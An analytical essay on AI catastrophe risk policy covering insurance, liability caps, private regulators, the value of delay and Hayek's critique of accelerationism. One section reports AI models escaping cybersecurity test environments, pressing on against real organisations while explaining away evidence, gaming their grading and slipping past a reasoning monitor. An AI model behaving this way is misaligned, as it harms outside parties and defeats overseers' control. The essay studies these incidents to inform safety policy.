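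Compulsory cover would not stop the firm with $100 billion from going ahead with the release if insurers priced the risk accurately. Suppose the firm had to buy $20 billion of cover that pays once its own assets are gone. The fair premium is 1 per cent of that, or $0.2 billion, so the firm's expected loss rises from $1 billion to $1.2 billion, which is still less than its gain. The cover would have to exceed $100 billion to change the firm's decision, and Trout thinks the market could provide only a fifth of that.

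An insurer that couldn't judge the risk might charge much more. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that even a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover would cost 6 to 10 per cent of the amount insured. At 10 per cent, $20 billion of cover would cost $2 billion, and the release would not go ahead. But that price would mainly reflect the insurer's ignorance, so a safer lab might have to pay almost as much. Trout expects insurers to refuse to sell more than about $500 million of cover.

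He would therefore require only the leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of catastrophe cover, and encourage them to form a mutual insurer, which they would jointly own and could staff with their own engineers. He would forbid them to use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive leaves the lab judging its own risk. Allen notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered using one.

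**Could investors supply the price instead?** In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose AI catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance, receive a high yearly payment from the labs, and lose their money if a defined disaster happens. For a bond with a 2 per cent chance of total loss each year, Reti and Weil expect investors to demand a yearly payment of 10 to 14 per cent. Labs that score better on an independent index of safety practices would pay less. The bonds would create a public price for the risk of an AI disaster, which existing bonds and shares do not provide. Reti and Weil argue that even a failure to sell them would be informative.

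Catastrophe bonds might put a price on AI risk, but investors could stay away because nobody can define the disaster clearly. Waiting for a court ruling before paying out would be accurate but slow, and a measurable trigger, such as an AI acquiring resources on its own, is hard to specify. The available cover would also be small. Reti and Weil estimate that five labs paying $10 million a year each could initially support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The larger figure is 0.005 per cent of a $10 trillion loss.

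### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which requires reactor owners to carry insurance and limits their liability. An industry coalition that included researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI sketched a version of the Act for AI in July 2026. The nuclear figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), and the AI figures come from Allen.

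| Who pays | Nuclear accident at one reactor | Sketch for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | First $500 million | About $500 million |
| The whole industry, after an accident | Up to about $15.8 billion, shared among 95 reactors | Low tens of billions |
| Government | Congress decides | Federal backing above the industry's share |

Nuclear insurers paid promptly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They advanced living expenses to families who left the area, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Cover is also cheap. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million in 2025 for its $500 million of private cover, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is about 0.2 per cent of the amount covered, compared with the 6 to 10 per cent that Trout heard for AI. But nuclear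 insurers can inspect about a hundred reactors that a public agency already regulates closely.

Critics call the limit on liability a subsidy. Damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has exceeded $90 billion. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, leaving more than $42 billion to victims or taxpayers. In effect, the Act makes reactor owners judgment-proof above the limit. It helps people recover from a large accident, but it keeps damage above the limit out of the price of nuclear power.

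In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) still considers the Act a good model for AI. He would put limited, strict liability on developers alone, for catastrophes and near-catastrophes. Allen objects that a reactor accident happens in one known place, while a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once, so it would be much harder to decide what counts as one accident.

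The industry's shared payment is perhaps the most useful part to copy, because it gives each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety. In Lawfare, Benjamin Gil Friedman proposes shared residual liability, under which frontier AI firms would together cover what one of them can't pay. Five firms with $100 billion each could pay $500 billion, or 5 per cent of the $10 trillion. Weil estimates that sharing liability makes the largest harm that can be compensated less than ten times larger.

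To go further, the government has to charge for the risk before anything happens. In his paper on uninsurable risks, Trout proposes a compulsory fee for each large training run, based on the expected cost of the disasters it might lead to. The government once charged nuclear operators for its backing, but it based the fee on a plant's power output, so operators saved nothing by running a plant more carefully. Trout would instead base the fee on a survey of experts, including the developers, and pay bonuses for answers that turn out more common than the group predicted. If respondents expect 20 per cent of the group to call a danger serious and 35 per cent do, those who called it serious earn a bonus. In theory, respondents then earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too.

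A fee can even cover extinction, because the company pays it before any disaster happens. For the $10 trillion danger, a 1 per cent estimate gives a fee of $100 billion, so the firm would drop the project. The experts could be far off without changing this, because any estimate above one in 5,000 makes the fee larger than the $2 billion gain. But the price doesn't come from a market. Officials choose the questions and put a value on each disaster, and developers have an obvious reason to give low estimates. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting its fee. Hayek would probably have distrusted the resulting fee, though it leaves every decision about how to make a model safer to its developers.

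### Hiring a private regulator

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a market for regulation. They introduced the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government chooses the result it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses several private regulators. Each AI company has to hire one. The regulators compete to find the cheapest and least disruptive way of achieving the result, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails. Officials need to know what result they want and how to measure it, but they can leave the methods to the regulators.

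A company will prefer a lenient regulator. If a strict one would find problems that cost $50 million to fix and a lenient one would find only $10 million worth, hiring the lenient one saves $40 million. Hadfield and Clark answer that all regulators must achieve the required result to keep their licences, so they are not allowed to compete on how well they meet public goals. If the lenient regulator also achieves that result, it is the more efficient of the two.

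The government also has to pay regulators in the right way. *Both eyes open* (2023) models the choices of AI companies and private regulators, and warns against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies behave better under a vigilant regulator, so that regulator catches nobody and earns nothing. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found.

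Several American states have taken up a version of this idea from the nonprofit Fathom, which also sponsored Allen's paper. Connecticut enacted a pilot in June 2026. From July 2027 the state may license up to five private verifiers, and companies that volunteer for verification can use it as evidence in court. A bill in Ohio would go further and presume that a verified company is not liable for the harms its verifier checked for. A victim could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, misrepresentation or concealment. California's Senate Bill 813 would also protect certified systems from liability, and draft federal legislation would require large developers to hire verifiers.

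Weil compares this arrangement to the credit rating agencies before the 2007–08 financial crisis, when banks shopped for the agency that would rate their securities most generously. Allen replies that the state would license the verifiers, and that the Connecticut and Ohio bills forbid verifiers' staff to own shares in the companies they check. Those rules help, but a verifier still loses income when a customer leaves, and because there are only a few frontier labs, one customer might provide most of its revenue. It is also difficult for verifiers to be independent because much of the expertise is inside the labs. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests limiting the share of verifiers' staff who come from the industry.

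Ohio's bill would also lower the price that liability puts on risk. The firm with $100 billion has an expected loss from catastrophe of $1 billion if courts can hold it liable, but close to nothing if verification protects it. Safety would then depend on the verifier, which is even more judgment-proof than the lab because it can lose only its own business. An insurer that relies on a verifier's report at least has its own money at stake.

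Licensing works best for results that officials can count, such as how often a customer-service model reveals someone's bank details. It works badly for catastrophes. To be 95 per cent confident that a regulator keeps the chance of a catastrophe below one in 1,000 per lab per year, the government would need about 3,000 lab-years without a catastrophe. With five labs, that would take 600 years, and the labs would have to stay the same throughout. The government would instead have to judge regulators by tests of the models and inspections of the labs, so officials would still need to know a good deal about methods.

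## Can trial and error deal with irreversible harm?

Markets let people make mistakes and then correct them. Suppose a navigation app sends lorries down a lane too narrow for them. A driver gets stuck, complains and switches to a rival app, and the company corrects its map. Accelerationists expect the same process to deal with most of AI's dangers.

Trial and error works for the app because everyone survives the failure, somebody notices it, the driver can trace it to the app instead of blaming his own steering, and he finds out early enough for the correction to help other drivers. Asbestos did not meet the last condition, because the cancers it causes usually take decades to appear, and builders had put it into millions of homes before people understood how much harm it did.

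An AI catastrophe could fail any of the four conditions, and extinction would leave nobody to learn from it. Prices may not give much warning either, because people who know about such a danger often can't profit from knowing.

### Wildavsky's case for making mistakes

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gives the best-known defence of learning from mistakes in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasts anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. Banning the sale of a drug until its maker has proved it safe is anticipation, while a drug industry that can respond quickly to a new disease is a form of resilience.

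His objection to anticipation is close to Hayek's objection to planning. He called anticipation "a mode of control by a central mind", a phrase quoted in Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his book. Officials can list many possible dangers, but they can't tell in advance which ones are real. Each false alarm uses up money and attention that people will need when a danger nobody listed arrives. If people may try only what is guaranteed against error, they will make fewer new errors but also learn less.

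Wildavsky also argued that richer societies are safer because they have more to fall back on. The Los Angeles earthquake of 1971 killed few people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua the next year killed thousands. The contrast supports the accelerationists' case for growth. But Los Angeles also had building codes, which were a form of anticipation, even though California had tightened them based on what people learned from earlier earthquakes.

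Wildavsky described trial and error as a way of accepting small dangers to avoid or reduce large ones, so the trials have to be small. He agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he thought resilience was usually better. Ten years earlier, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) had described a situation in which the slightest error might spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe. In that situation, people would need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover".

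Wildavsky was slow to believe that such a situation had arrived. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island began on 28 March 1979. Four days later, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident refuted him in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the journal American Scientist. He wrote that accidents are part of life, and he doubted that real risks had risen as fast, in so many areas at once, as people's fear of them.

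People were able to survive the accident and learn from it partly because the reactor stood inside a containment building, which its designers had included in case of a severe accident. Because they had planned for the failure that nobody could have put right, the industry was free to learn from failures it could recover from. Wildavsky's two strategies therefore work well together, and his book is a better argument for containing AI experiments than for leaving them alone.

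Resilience also needs a society that can recover. Hidden Cove tests the theory on *The Road*, Cormac McCarthy's novel about a father and son walking through a dead, ash-covered country. The father still lives by trial and error. He opens one locked hatch and finds horrors, then opens another and finds enough food for months. But no markets or institutions are left to pass on what he learns, so his discoveries help nobody except his son.

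### What is it worth to wait?

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied decisions that nobody can reverse, such as building on a wilderness. If people will later learn more about what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone now has an extra value, because they can still build on it then. This quasi-option value, as economists call it, gives even people who care only about the average result a reason for caution. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

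Suppose a lab has a new model with a 90 per cent chance of being safe. Releasing it now brings a gain of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it isn't, so the expected value is 90 minus 100, or −10. The lab could instead wait until it knows whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would cut the gain to 90. It would then release the model only if it was safe, and the expected value would be 90 per cent of 90, or 81.

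If the lab could repair the harm for 50, it should release the model at once. The expected value would be 90 minus 5, or 85, which is more than it would get by waiting. Wildavsky's argument works well for repairable harms, which probably include most of what goes wrong with AI today.

| Harm if the model is dangerous | Release now | Wait, learn the truth, then decide | Wait, learn nothing, then release |
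|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, beyond repair | −10 | 81 | −19 |
| 50, the cost of repair | 85 | 81 | 76 |

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it doesn't reveal everything. Suppose the harm is irreversible, and tests during the delay would catch half of dangerous models without wrongly flagging any safe ones. Waiting is then worth 81 minus 50, or 31. Even if the tests caught only a fifth of dangerous models, waiting would still be better than never releasing the model.

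The last column of the table contains the accelerationists' best reply, which is that waiting has only disadvantages if we learn nothing from it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone built on the land. That assumption is reasonable for a wilderness, which biologists can study while it is undeveloped. Depp and the Adam Smith Institute think AI is different, because people discover its dangers by using it.

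Even if they are right, that justifies only a small trial when the harm is irreversible, because a full release now is worth −10 and never releasing is worth 0. Suppose the lab first gives the model to 1 per cent of its customers. If the model is dangerous, the trial does 1 per cent of the harm, or 10, and reveals the problem. The expected value is 81 minus 1, or 80, which is almost as good as knowing beforehand whether the model is dangerous.

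This works only if a small trial does little harm. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, releasing it to 1 per cent of customers does about 1 per cent of the damage of a full release. But a single customer who learns from it how to make a dangerous virus might do as much damage as a full release would, and so might a model that escapes its developers' control. If so, the small trial is worth 81 minus 100, or −19. The accelerationists' reply is therefore good for harms that grow with the number of users, but poor for the harms that mainly concern people worried about catastrophe.

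### When models got out of their tests

Several labs accidentally ran small trials of this kind in 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this led Anthropic to search its own test records. The company began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations.

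The models were supposed to attack a fictional target in a simulation. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Meta reported a similar incident on 6 August. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) also describes an incident with a different cause, in which UK AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and some of them took potentially harmful actions against real people and organisations. The institute contained this within about an hour of discovering it. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that on 18 September Google confirmed three incidents.

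These failures met the first of the four conditions, since the damage was limited to a few organisations' systems and data. They did much worse on the second. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Google's incidents happened in May, but the firm that ran the tests didn't tell the labs concerned until late July, and the public didn't hear until September. Anthropic's January case went unnoticed until August. None of these failures was exposed by customers or share prices. Anthropic looked for incidents because a rival had published its own failure.

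Anthropic took longer to explain the incidents than to find them. In July, it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models seemed to believe that everything around them was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the records and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had explained away inconvenient evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly. It looked for a single root cause in their training but did not find one.

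The July report also described the newest of the three models as somewhat reassuring, because it stopped as soon as it identified its target as real. But when researchers reran that case, the model continued in most attempts, so the first result may have been luck. Sabin reports that Google's model also stopped when it identified the companies it had reached as real, but without similar reruns it's hard to know whether it would usually do so.

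Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company acted on what it learned. A new filter blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. Outside testers must now check that the environment is sealed before every test, and their instructions must state what is off limits. The company also added tests for the behaviour itself. In one simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That looks like progress, though Anthropic is cautious about how far simulation results carry over to the real world.

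Accelerationists can find considerable support for their argument in this episode. Anthropic's checks before release had shown no sign of misbehaviour this serious, which emerged through contact with the real internet. The company's first search found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If bad runs are scattered at random, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 4 per cent chance of including one. Some failures may be so rare that labs will see them only after very heavy use.

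But the labs learned this from failures during tests, without having to sell anything. They can also learn by causing failures deliberately. Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, where another model faked the results of every action, the trained model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Models with ordinary training did not misbehave as much. Anthropic learned something useful about how dangerous behaviour arises without exposing anyone outside the company to the model. So a lab that delays a release can still learn something, though perhaps not everything it would learn from the release.

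Developers can also undo mistakes during training in a way they can't after release. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model was learning to game its grading, went back to a copy saved before the problem appeared, and lost three days of work.

Competition between labs reveals much less about what works when the labs share a supplier and make the same mistake. One outside firm, Irregular, ran the tests in which the Anthropic, Meta and Google models got out, and it told Sabin that the same security issues were behind Google's incidents and those at other labs.

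### What do small errors teach about large ones?

A small error is a useful warning about a large one if both have the same cause. A model that explains away evidence that it is doing harm could do far more damage as it becomes more capable, so Anthropic's work on that tendency may well make a catastrophe less likely. Finding the fault in the test environment was also worthwhile, because a more capable model could have done more with the same open connection.

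However, these incidents were fairly easy to learn from. Anthropic found that the models stuck to their assigned task, did not work with other agents and never tried to hide what they had done. A model that concealed its actions might leave no record. Even without concealment, one type of monitor that Anthropic tested afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It read the model's written reasoning and concluded from it that the surroundings were simulated and nobody was being harmed.

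A record of recovering from errors is also weaker evidence than it seems that the next error will be recoverable. Suppose a lab has had 20 serious errors and recovered from all of them. If the next error is of the same kind, the lab can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of not recovering is below about 14 per cent, which isn't very reassuring when the worst case is extinction. The next error may also be of a different kind, because later models will be more capable.

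Labs try to learn about dangers without suffering irreversible harm by defining early-warning thresholds, which a model should cross well before it becomes dangerous. This is sensible, but it works only if someone notices in time that a model has crossed a threshold. METR's finding that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed one came out only on 5 November.

### Delay can be irreversible too

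Delaying AI can also cause irreversible harm. If AI finds a cure next year instead of this year, people the cure would have saved will die in between. Wildavsky thought a safety rule should at least save more people than it kills, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*. Accelerationists are right to insist on this test.

Roughly 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 6 million deaths, or about 0.075 per cent of the 8 billion people alive. The delay would pass Wildavsky's test, applied only to people now alive, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to lower that chance by almost 0.4 points.

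Those numbers are small, so a delay that made AI safer could be justified even if millions of people died because of it. But if nobody learned anything during the delay, the same 6 million people would die and no one would be saved. The harm also depends on what gets delayed, since a lab could hold back its most capable general model while hospitals and drug companies went on using existing ones.

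Rules can also be hard to reverse. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew during both world wars and the Depression, and kept some of its new powers afterwards. For example, employers began withholding income tax from most workers' wages in 1943 to help pay for the war, and they still do. An accelerationist can reasonably fear that a temporary pause on AI would become permanent.

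We can use the earlier example to judge how much this fear should count. Suppose a dangerous model would do irreparable harm of 500 instead of 1,000. Releasing now is worth 90 minus 50, or 40, and waiting to learn whether the model is dangerous is worth 81. Any chance that the government will never lift the pause reduces the value of waiting in proportion, but waiting is still better as long as that chance is below about 50 per cent. With the original harm of 1,000, even a permanent pause would be better than immediate release.

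Higgs's history also includes reversals, such as the American government ending most wartime rationing and price controls soon after 1945. His theory also gives accelerationists a reason to want some precautions. He held that governments seize lasting powers in a crisis, and a serious AI disaster would be one. A law that Congress passed in the month after it would probably be harsher than anything under discussion now.

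Arrow and Fisher's reasoning supports ICLE's advice to wait before regulating only when the rule would be harder to undo than the harm. Otherwise, it supports regulating first and relaxing the rule as people learn more.

Government control of AI and government inaction could each lead to a lasting concentration of power. A government that took control of advanced AI for safety's sake might use it to stay in office indefinitely. If governments did nothing, the company that won the race to develop advanced AI might become too powerful for any later government to restrain. Someone who worries about both risks should prefer limits that leave several developers in business and expire unless renewed.

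### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. He asks how long a society should keep using an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Both the growth and the danger end when the society stops using it.

The model compares the value of staying alive with the value of getting richer. It assumes that a year of life today is worth about six times a person's annual consumption, so a 1 per cent chance of extinction is as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption in every future year. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10 per cent in every future year, so it is worth the risk.

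As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them compared with staying alive. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, which economists call log utility. The society should then stop when

6 + ln c = g/δ

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. With growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 10, so ln c has to reach 4. That happens after 40 years, when people are about 55 times richer. By then there is about a 33 per cent chance that AI has killed everyone.

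If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the right-hand side is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the society should never start using the AI.

The table adds two more cases. In one of them, extra consumption loses its value faster, which is a common assumption in economics.

| Yearly risk | Value of extra consumption | Years of AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
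|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Log utility | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2% | Log utility | None | Unchanged | None |
| 0.5% | Log utility | 140 | 1.2 million times today's | 50% |
| 1% | Falls faster | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

The third row is strange because halving the yearly danger from AI raises the total danger from 33 to 50 per cent, as the society uses AI for much longer. This happens because log utility puts no limit on how much good wealth can do, so a society will always accept more danger for enough money. In the last row there is a limit, and even infinite wealth would not be worth more than a 14 per cent chance of extinction. That seems closer to how most people think about their own lives.

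Longer lives strengthen the case for AI much more than wealth does, because AI could then extend lives as well as end them. If AI doubled everyone's remaining years, a person who cared only about their own life expectancy would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of dying at once. Someone who also cared about future generations would accept a much smaller risk, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

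The simple model leaves out the chance to learn by waiting, which Arrow and Fisher thought most important, because the society knows the risk from the beginning and the risk never changes. An extension of the model on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, also considers pauses. In August 2025 its author corrected a mistake in the code, and in the new version a pause was the best choice in some cases.

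Under log utility, the society should use AI for decades if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, but should never start if the risk is above about 1.7 per cent. Nobody can yet measure the risk from frontier AI precisely enough to distinguish 1 per cent from 1.7 per cent.

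## Does the pretence of knowledge also count against confident accelerationism?

Hayek aimed his best-known warning about false confidence at his own profession. He gave *The Pretence of Knowledge* (Hayek, 1974) as his lecture for the Nobel memorial prize in economics in December 1974, when inflation was rising fast. He said that most economists had recommended the policies that caused the inflation, and that "as a profession we have made a mess of things". He used the phrase "pretence of knowledge" to mean acting as if one could predict and control a complex society in detail. Accelerationists accuse regulators of this pretence but make confident forecasts themselves, as do people who warn of an AI catastrophe.

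### Causes that nobody can measure

The policies Hayek attacked rested on the theory that employment rises and falls with total spending, so a government can secure full employment by keeping spending high. He conceded that this was probably the only theory of unemployment with strong statistical support, but he thought it was false. He believed widespread unemployment comes from a mismatch between what people want to buy and how workers are distributed across industries.

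Suppose a town has 100 unemployed car workers and 100 unfilled hospital jobs. Extra public spending may lead people to buy more cars, so the car workers are rehired, but their jobs last only as long as the extra spending does, and the hospitals are still short of staff. Hayek thought changes in wages and prices would move workers to where they were needed. But nobody can measure the mismatch, because that would require knowing the wages at which everyone would find work. So economists studied total spending, which they could measure, and treated it as the only cause that mattered.

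This is a useful warning, but it's easy to abuse, since anyone can claim that the real cause is one nobody can measure. Hayek's safeguard was the philosopher Karl Popper's test, that events must be able to prove a scientific theory wrong. In the lecture, Hayek forecast that unemployment would return once inflation stopped accelerating, but he gave no date or figure. American unemployment did pass 10 per cent in 1982 as inflation came down, though the economists he was attacking could explain that too.

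Hayek borrowed the term "organised complexity" from the scientist Warren Weaver. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas from averages over its molecules. In organised complexity, the result also depends on how the parts are connected. Suppose ten banks each lend to one other bank, and a bank fails if its borrower fails. One failure brings down two banks if they lend to each other in pairs, but all ten if they lend in a ring, even though the averages are the same in both cases.

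Hayek thought that in such systems people usually have to settle for pattern predictions, which forecast the general kind of outcome but not particular events. His example is a ball game between a few people of "approximately equal skill". Someone who knew the state of each player's attention, heart and muscles at every moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can find all that out. A spectator who knows the rules can still predict what kinds of moves the players will make. Events can still prove such predictions wrong.

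Hayek concluded that people should provide the right conditions for society to grow, as a gardener does for plants, rather than try to shape it as a craftsman shapes an object.

### Physics and the "will of the universe"

The founders of effective accelerationism, Verdon and Bayeslord, think society is too chaotic for anyone to control, yet they forecast where it is heading. Their *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from Jeremy England's idea that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself in ways that absorb and spread out more of it (dissipative adaptation). They infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy. They see life, intelligence and capitalism as products of this tendency, and expect it to favour ever larger and smarter civilisations. They write that effective accelerationism aims to follow the "will of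 the universe".

They cite a real piece of physics, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. In its simplest form, it compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^σ

Here σ is the entropy the process produces (roughly, how much it spreads energy out), in suitable units. If σ is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. This helps explain why eggs don't unscramble, but it doesn't imply that a future which produces more entropy is likelier than a different future which produces less. Comparing the two also requires knowing how likely each is to run backwards, and nobody knows that for civilisations. Hayek thought that finding out such particular facts was the real difficulty, and that science could do little to solve it.

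A tendency in nature doesn't give anyone a reason to help it along. Even if the universe favoured energy-hungry civilisations, people might not enjoy living in one, or might not exist at all. Verdon and Bayeslord say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so their prediction could come true in a world where machines had replaced humanity. A reader's comment under the post imagines a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil.

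*The Counter-Revolution of Science* (Hayek, 1952) uses "scientism" to mean slavish imitation of the methods and language of natural science in fields where they don't belong. One of Hayek's examples, social "energetics", is close to e/acc. The industrialist Ernest Solvay and the chemists Wilhelm Ostwald and Frederick Soddy developed forms of it. They reasoned that since everything is ultimately energy, people should plan in units of energy and ignore what each thing is useful for, which would make a sack of coal worth more than a dose of penicillin.

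Hayek also criticised the sociologist Auguste Comte for treating humanity as a single "social being". Verdon and Bayeslord call civilisation a "meta-meta-organism" and capitalism "a form of intelligence". Hayek admired what markets achieve, but he thought it was a mistake to treat society as a whole as something like a mind.

The charge of scientism therefore seems fair when applied to e/acc's forecasts. Verdon and Bayeslord have a partial defence, since one can sometimes predict the long-run pattern of a chaotic system. Nobody can forecast London's weather for a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. However, that prediction is based on many past years, and there is no past case of a civilisation building machines smarter than itself on which to base e/acc's forecasts.

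Some of their predictions are also far too specific to be predictions of patterns. They write that there is "no need to worry" about "zombie" intelligence, meaning very intelligent machines that aren't conscious, because conscious ones will have an evolutionary advantage. Scientists don't agree on what makes anything conscious, so accelerationists can hardly know whether consciousness would help a machine compete, and their claim to know is as clear a case of pretended knowledge as any they accuse regulators of.

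### A religion of engineers

Andreessen defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and Hayek spent years attacking the ideal of conscious control. In *Engineers and Planners*, a chapter of the 1952 book, Hayek argues that engineers are used to having a single goal, known resources and a complete blueprint, and that planners want to run society the same way. He adds that people who build machines to extract as much power as possible come to treat maximum power as "a value in itself". Andreessen wants to raise everyone to American levels of energy use and then multiply the total by 1,000. By his own account of prices, the right amount of energy depends on what people would give up for it, which he can't know.

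But Hayek was objecting to one plan for everybody. Andreessen mostly wants many entrepreneurs to pursue separate plans, which Hayek called competition. Andreessen also denies being a utopian and says he believes in testing ideas empirically. His "deliberate propulsion" conflicts with Hayek only if the state does the propelling, for example by choosing which technology to subsidise.

Andreessen's forecasts are harder to defend. He wants people to propel technology to "ensure the fulfillment" of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, which holds that technological advances speed up further advances, and to keep an "upward spiral" going forever. But if this acceleration depends on people's efforts, it isn't a law like gravity and it can fail. Andreessen himself quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says the future is "open, not predetermined", and if that is true, Andreessen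 can hope for endless growth but can't promise it.

The political scientist Henry Farrell, who had already called the manifesto a creed, developed the comparison with Hayek in *No Exit Opportunities* (American Affairs, 2024). He writes that Silicon Valley's cult of progress is Hayek's "religion of the engineers" with "the valences reversed", because its followers worship markets and AI instead of the state.

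The phrase comes from the title of a chapter in *The Counter-Revolution of Science* about the followers of the French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon. Saint-Simon thought that God had subjected the universe to a single law, universal gravitation, and he wanted a Council of Newton to direct everyone's work. After he died in 1825, his followers, many of them young engineers, taught that a law of development was carrying humanity towards a "universal association". They proposed that a central bank should own all land, factories and tools and hand them out to the most capable people. Their leader, Barthélemy-Prosper Enfantin, turned the movement into a church with two Supreme Fathers, public confession and travelling preachers. Many of its members later did useful work on railways and canals.

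The resemblance is partly real. Verdon and Bayeslord write of "having faith" in a process and of speeding it towards its "asymptotic limit", and like Saint-Simon they look to physics for the direction of history. But Farrell's reversal makes a big difference, because Enfantin ridiculed the idea that a society could exist without a directing intelligence, whereas e/acc's founders want society to adapt without one. They share the Saint-Simonians' belief in a law of history, but not their plan for the bank, which was the part closest to the central planning Hayek opposed.

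Calling a belief a religion also doesn't show that it's false. Farrell mocks the idea that "profits and progress point in exactly the same direction" in a passage that the journalist Kevin Drum quotes in *Progress is good*. Drum replies that the world's prosperity depends on technological progress, and the history of the last two or three centuries supports him. He then predicts that advanced AI will bring progress with fewer harmful effects because it will be smarter. There is much less evidence for that, since a smarter system can also do more damage if someone misuses it.

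Farrell thinks that many people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe in progress, but that their business interests make it hard for them to see flaws in their theory. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, which gives outsiders good reason to check his forecasts but doesn't make them wrong. Farrell also criticizes the movement worried about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), which he calls a cult.

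### Do forecasts of danger claim too much?

Hayek attacked forecasters of disaster in the same lecture. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for an international group called the Club of Rome, used a computer model to argue that the world would reach the limits of growth within a hundred years if existing trends continued. Hayek complained that the media had given it "enormous publicity" while ignoring "devastating criticism" from experts. Andreessen, who lists "the limits of growth" among his enemies, has Hayek's support on this point.

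The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is open to a similar complaint. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and called for an urgent pause or slowdown.

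Lifland and colleagues' most important evidence was METR's assessment of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR estimated progress at 1.9 times the earlier pace, measured by an index that combines many tests. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

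Each step is uncertain. Under different assumptions about how hard the tests were, METR's 1.9 could be from 1.1 to 2.9, and by the same arithmetic AI's effect could be from about 1.1 to 2.5. METR called the 80 per cent a guess. Hayek's warning that measurable things crowd out important ones also applies, because most of the tests have clear goals and checkable results, so the index may miss abilities that are harder to test, such as deciding which research is worth doing.

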